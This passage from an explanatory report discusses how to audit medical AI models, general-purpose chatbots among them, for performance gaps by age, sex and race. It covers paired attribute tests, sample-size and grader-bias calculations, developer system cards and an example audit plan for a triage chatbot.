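A model can appear fair because it performs badly for everyone, as in the MAMA-MIA competition. *FairLLaVA* (2026) uses a quality score called GREEN to compare models that write chest X-ray reports. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps by race and age, but its overall score was 16.1, compared with 34.3 for the researchers' own model.

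Specialist models were still well ahead of general-purpose models in some tests. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly classified 52.8% of mammograms as cancer or not in EMBED, a collection from the Emory hospitals, compared with a published 82.3% for the specialist Mammo-CLIP. Newer general-purpose models may do better. Results for AI that performs many tasks can also be reported by group, as *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) does for a specialist model by age and breast density, with confidence intervals.

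*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports the fullest audit by age. It examines CheXzero, the specialist chest X-ray model mentioned earlier, which can look for conditions named in a text prompt. The researchers selected 48 findings from a Spanish dataset, each with more than 100 images and an AUC of at least 0.7. For 45 of them, the share of cases the model missed differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Gaps by sex were smaller but exceeded 5 points for 31 findings.

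Small samples probably inflated some of these gaps. Patients aged 18 to 40 supplied about 9% of the dataset's images, and those over 80 about 23%. For a finding with 100 images, that would mean about 9 younger and 23 older patients. If the model missed 30% of cases at both ages, chance would produce a gap above 20 points about a quarter of the time, but it would not produce gaps that large for 45 of 48 findings.

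The researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. The model diagnosed as well as the radiologists overall but had larger gaps between groups. The published *p*-values, one of them below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are implausibly small for 666 X-rays. Repeated sampling, as in the Emory patch analysis, is a possible reason. The comparison is still useful because the radiologists and the model read the same X-rays.

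CheXzero's internal representation contained enough information about age for a simple classifier to distinguish patients aged 18 to 40 from the others with an AUC of 0.94. *LMOD+* (2025) instead asked multimodal models to state a patient's age group and sex from images of the eye. Their answers were close to random guessing, which the researchers interpret as no detectable demographic bias. That conclusion goes too far, because a model may contain information about age that it doesn't state when asked, and it may diagnose younger patients less accurately without being able to guess anyone's age. Only a comparison of diagnostic accuracy by age would show whether the models perform worse for some age groups.

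### Changing one detail

In a paired attribute test, an auditor gives a model two versions of the same request that differ only in one stated characteristic, such as age or ethnicity. For example, the auditor can replace "I am 35" with "I am 75" and leave everything else unchanged. Mammography has no equivalent, because an auditor cannot change only the patient's age in a mammogram.

In the largest medical example, Mahmud Omar's team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and advanced imaging more often for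 patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing.

The clinical details were identical, so the difference must come from the description of the patient. But the test alone doesn't show which recommendation was right. If the models recommended more scans for high-income patients, they may have recommended unnecessary scans for that group or left out necessary ones for everyone else. A patient's circumstances can also justify different care. A homeless patient may need a different discharge plan from someone with the same injury and a home.

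Age is especially difficult to audit because it changes the probability of many diseases. Chest pain, for example, should often lead to different advice at 25 and at 75. An auditor who counted every difference as bias would penalise a model for giving appropriate advice. Doctors should first decide the correct advice for each version of a case, and the audit should then compare how often the model gives it for each version.

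Eloundou and colleagues used names instead of stated characteristics. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers replayed the first messages of real conversations with different names attached. They compared six OpenAI models across 66 common tasks, such as writing a CV, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

The answers showed no statistically significant differences in quality, including accuracy. Another language model checked pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes. It flagged gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs from random English prompts. But the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2% when the task was to write a story, so the overall average greatly understated the problem for that kind of request.

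### How many pairs an audit needs

In a hypothetical audit, doctors judge whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers to the same medical questions when the user is 35 and when the user is 75.

| | Acceptable at 75 | Not acceptable at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable at 35 | 68% | 7% |
| Not acceptable at 35 | 3% | 22% |

The chatbot gives acceptable answers to 75% of the questions at age 35 and 71% at age 75. All of the 4-point gap comes from the 10% of pairs in which only one answer is acceptable. With the earlier formula for paired comparisons, 80% power requires

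n = 2.80² × [0.07 + 0.03 − (0.07 − 0.03)²] ÷ 0.04² ≈ 482

A slightly more exact version gives about 490 pairs. If the auditor used different questions for the two ages, detecting a difference between 75% and 71% would take

n = 2.80² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.71 × 0.29) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,930

questions per group. The paired test needs about 980 answers in total, and the unpaired one about 3,900.

Random variation in the answers reduces this advantage, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time even if the user's age stays the same. If 17% of pairs favoured one version and 13% the other, the gap would still be 4 points, but the audit would need about 1,470 pairs. Auditors should also run some identical questions twice to see how often the answers differ by chance. Eloundou and colleagues allow for chance differences by subtracting the rate at which pairs reverse a stereotype from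 the rate at which they match it.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they are not if an auditor produces hundreds from one template. For example, "I am [age] and have had a headache for [number] days" can generate many questions, but the chatbot may handle nearly all of them in the same way. The usual adjustment is

effective number of pairs = number of pairs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

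where m is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 49 templates, 10 pairs from each and a correlation of 0.3, the 490 pairs are worth only about 132 independent ones. More pairs from the same 49 templates could never raise the effective number above about 163, so the auditor would have to write new templates.

Omar's 1.7 million recommendations similarly come from 1,000 cases. The study is still large, but its uncertainty depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of recommendations.

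### What paired tests miss

Older and younger people may describe an illness differently, have different symptoms and leave out different details. A paired test removes these differences by design. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name does not capture differences between groups in writing style or topic.

If a hypothetical chatbot's accuracy depended only on whether the message contained the important medical details, it could pass a paired test and still serve older users worse.

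| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with missing details | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy, complete messages | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy, incomplete messages | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, all messages | 86% | 78% |

The chatbot would give the same answers whatever age was stated, so the paired test would find no gap. In real use, older users would get 8 more wrong answers per 100 messages. The developer could reduce this gap by training the chatbot to ask for missing details, but the paired test would not show the need for it.

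Paired tests can also exaggerate a problem. Few people state their ethnicity when they ask about a sore knee, so a model may treat the statement as a sign that ethnicity is relevant and change its response more than it would in an ordinary conversation. A paired test is good evidence that a stated characteristic can change the answer, but measuring the gap between real groups requires messages written by members of those groups.

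### When a model grades the answers

Doctors cannot read millions of answers, so researchers often use another language model to grade them. If the grader is more lenient towards one group, it can create or hide a performance gap, much like the faulty tumour outlines in the breast MRI experiments.

In the next example, 80% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable for both age groups. The grader correctly passes 95% of the acceptable answers, but it also passes 10% of the unacceptable answers to younger users and 30% of those to older users. The measured pass rates are

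- younger users: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%
- older users: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 82%

The audit would report a 4-point gap that does not exist. If the grader's error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them:

true rate = (measured pass rate − share of unacceptable answers passed) ÷ (share of acceptable answers passed − share of unacceptable answers passed)

For older users, this gives (0.82 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 80%. But the auditor has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have checked. If doctors checked 200 answers to older users, only about 40 would be unacceptable, so the interval around the grader's 30% error rate would be about ±14 points. The corrected figure could then be from about 75% to 84%, a range too wide to detect a gap of 4 points.

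Eloundou and colleagues compared their grader's ratings with those of a diverse group of people. The ratings matched closely for harmful gender stereotypes but less closely for race. For some other features, the grader consistently reported differences that people did not see. A grader that is reliable for one characteristic may therefore be unreliable for another, so its reliability by age needs a separate check.

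Longer answers can also receive higher grades without giving better advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an adjustment for this on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points from a score out of 100. If a chatbot gave older users answers that were 1,000 characters longer, the unadjusted scores for older and younger users could differ by about 3 points because of length alone.

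Hiding the user's age from the grader would prevent some bias when it judges tone or clarity. But for medical advice, the grader usually needs the age to judge whether the answer is correct. Doctors could instead write the criteria for each case in advance, so that the grader only has to check whether the answer meets them.

### Audits by developers

OpenAI includes a version of the name test in its safety reports. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a test with more than 600 prompts, in conversations where the user has a typically male or female name. An older model, GPT-4o, grades the differences between the answers for harmful stereotypes.

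The test uses prompts that produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. This makes it harder than ordinary use, but a newer model may have weaknesses that these prompts don't reveal. OpenAI divides the result by 10 to estimate the difference in typical use, because it designed the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. The right divisor could vary between models. The test compares male and female names, so it provides no evidence about age or ethnicity.

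OpenAI tests answers to users under 18. The tests for GPT-6 Astra cover six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. Because these results compare two models in the same age group, they don't show whether teenagers get worse answers than adults. OpenAI also deliberately applies stricter rules to teenagers in some areas, so an auditor has to separate intended differences from failures.

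The bias section of a system card from Anthropic covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard question set. In a later summary, Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models performed similarly to earlier ones on bias and integrity. None of these headings covers how the quality of medical advice varies by age, so a hospital or health service would have to commission that comparison itself.

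### When the model changes

An audit of a general-purpose model can become outdated before publication. Ardakani and colleagues published their study of ChatGPT-5.2 in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report was out by late June, its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* followed, and GPT-6 Astra appeared on 3 September.

To measure a change between model versions, an auditor has to run the same questions with the same grader on both. OpenAI warns in the Astra report that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and test data change. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publication because it had configured the test incorrectly.

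A model's settings can also affect audit results. For the August update, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users and capability tests at the highest. A health service should test the model at the setting its patients will use, with any instructions the service adds to their messages.

On the other hand, this kind of audit is much quicker to repeat than one in mammography, where collecting enough cancers takes years. A new model can answer 980 stored questions within a day. But developers may eventually train a model on public questions. Ardakani and colleagues could not rule this out for the mammograms they used, which come from a public dataset. An auditor should keep at least some of the questions private.

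### Does the method transfer?

The case for applying subgroup audits to general-purpose models is strongest when the use is narrow. When a hospital uses such a model to look for pneumonia on X-rays, the model's broad abilities make little difference to the audit. The hospital knows the patients' ages, can confirm the diagnoses and can compare the share of missed cases by age, as researchers did for CheXzero. Paired tests can also show directly whether a stated characteristic changes the result, which mammography audits cannot do.

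One argument against auditing general-purpose models this way is that nobody can list everything people will ask them. Eloundou and colleagues' 66 tasks covered only about a third of the prompts in their data. Results on one task may also be a poor guide to results on another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examines three Chinese language models and finds that the type and size of bias varied with the model and the task. One of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. Combining these problems into a single fairness score would help neither group.

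Testing every task separately leads to the multiple-testing problem. One gender comparison and three racial comparisons on each of 66 tasks make 264 tests per model, which would produce about 13 false alarms at the 5% level if the model had no bias. Combinations of characteristics add more tests. For instance, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examines sex and race together in emergency triage.

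*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that developers and the organisations that deploy their models should concentrate on gathering and sharing information, since they cannot specify fair outcomes for unknown uses. This approach is sensible for developers but less convincing for a health service that has already chosen a use, because the service can define a correct outcome and decide how large a performance gap it will accept.

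Subgroup audits work much better for a particular use of a general-purpose model than for the model as a whole. A developer's general tests can reveal signs of likely problems, but they cannot replace an audit of the service that patients will use.

### An audit plan for medical advice by age

In this example, a health service wants to offer a chatbot that tells adults how urgently they need care. The numbers are illustrative.

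1. **Define the groups.** The main comparison is between users aged 30 to 49 and users aged 70 and over who ask about their own symptoms in English. The person asking and the person described are therefore the same. Other languages and questions about relatives need separate tests.

2. **Choose the measures.** One is the share of urgent cases in which the chatbot fails to recommend urgent care. The other is the share of non-urgent cases in which it recommends urgent care unnecessarily. The service decides in advance that a gap of 4 percentage points in missed urgent cases would be unacceptable.

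3. **Run a paired test.** Doctors write 490 urgent and 490 non-urgent cases, each based on a different medical record. They exclude any case in which age should change the advice. The chatbot answers each case at both ages in new conversations. If 10% of the urgent pairs differ and the measured gap is zero, the interval will be about ±2.8 points, which rules out a 4-point gap due to the stated age.

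4. **Collect real messages.** Patients at clinics and emergency departments type the question they would have asked the chatbot before they see a doctor. Their medical records later supply the age and diagnosis. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% of urgent cases recognised takes about 690 urgent patients per age group. If a fifth of patients need urgent care, that means about 3,450 patients per group. People who wrongly stayed at home will be missing, so the service should also recruit some patients who sought care late.

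5. **Check the grader.** A language model grades the answers against criteria that doctors wrote in advance. Doctors then review every pair in which the grades differ, about 49 of the 490 urgent pairs, and a random sample of the rest. They also grade a sample of answers to real messages from each age group, without seeing the model's grades.

6. **Look for the cause of any gap.** If the chatbot misses more urgent cases among older patients, the auditor takes their real messages and changes only the stated age. If the errors disappear, the chatbot is reacting to age itself. If they remain, the auditor restores the original age and adds the missing medical details. An improvement would suggest that the chatbot should ask more questions before it gives advice.

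7. **Decide what to do.** The service launches the chatbot for both groups only if the results rule out an unacceptable gap and the chatbot misses few urgent cases at either age. If the result for older users is uncertain, a nurse reviews their conversations while the service collects more cases.

8. **Repeat the test after every change.** The service records the model version, settings and instructions. Before it accepts an update, it runs the private paired questions on the old and new versions with the same grader. It also continues to collect real messages with confirmed diagnoses, because the paired questions would not reveal a change in how patients describe their symptoms.
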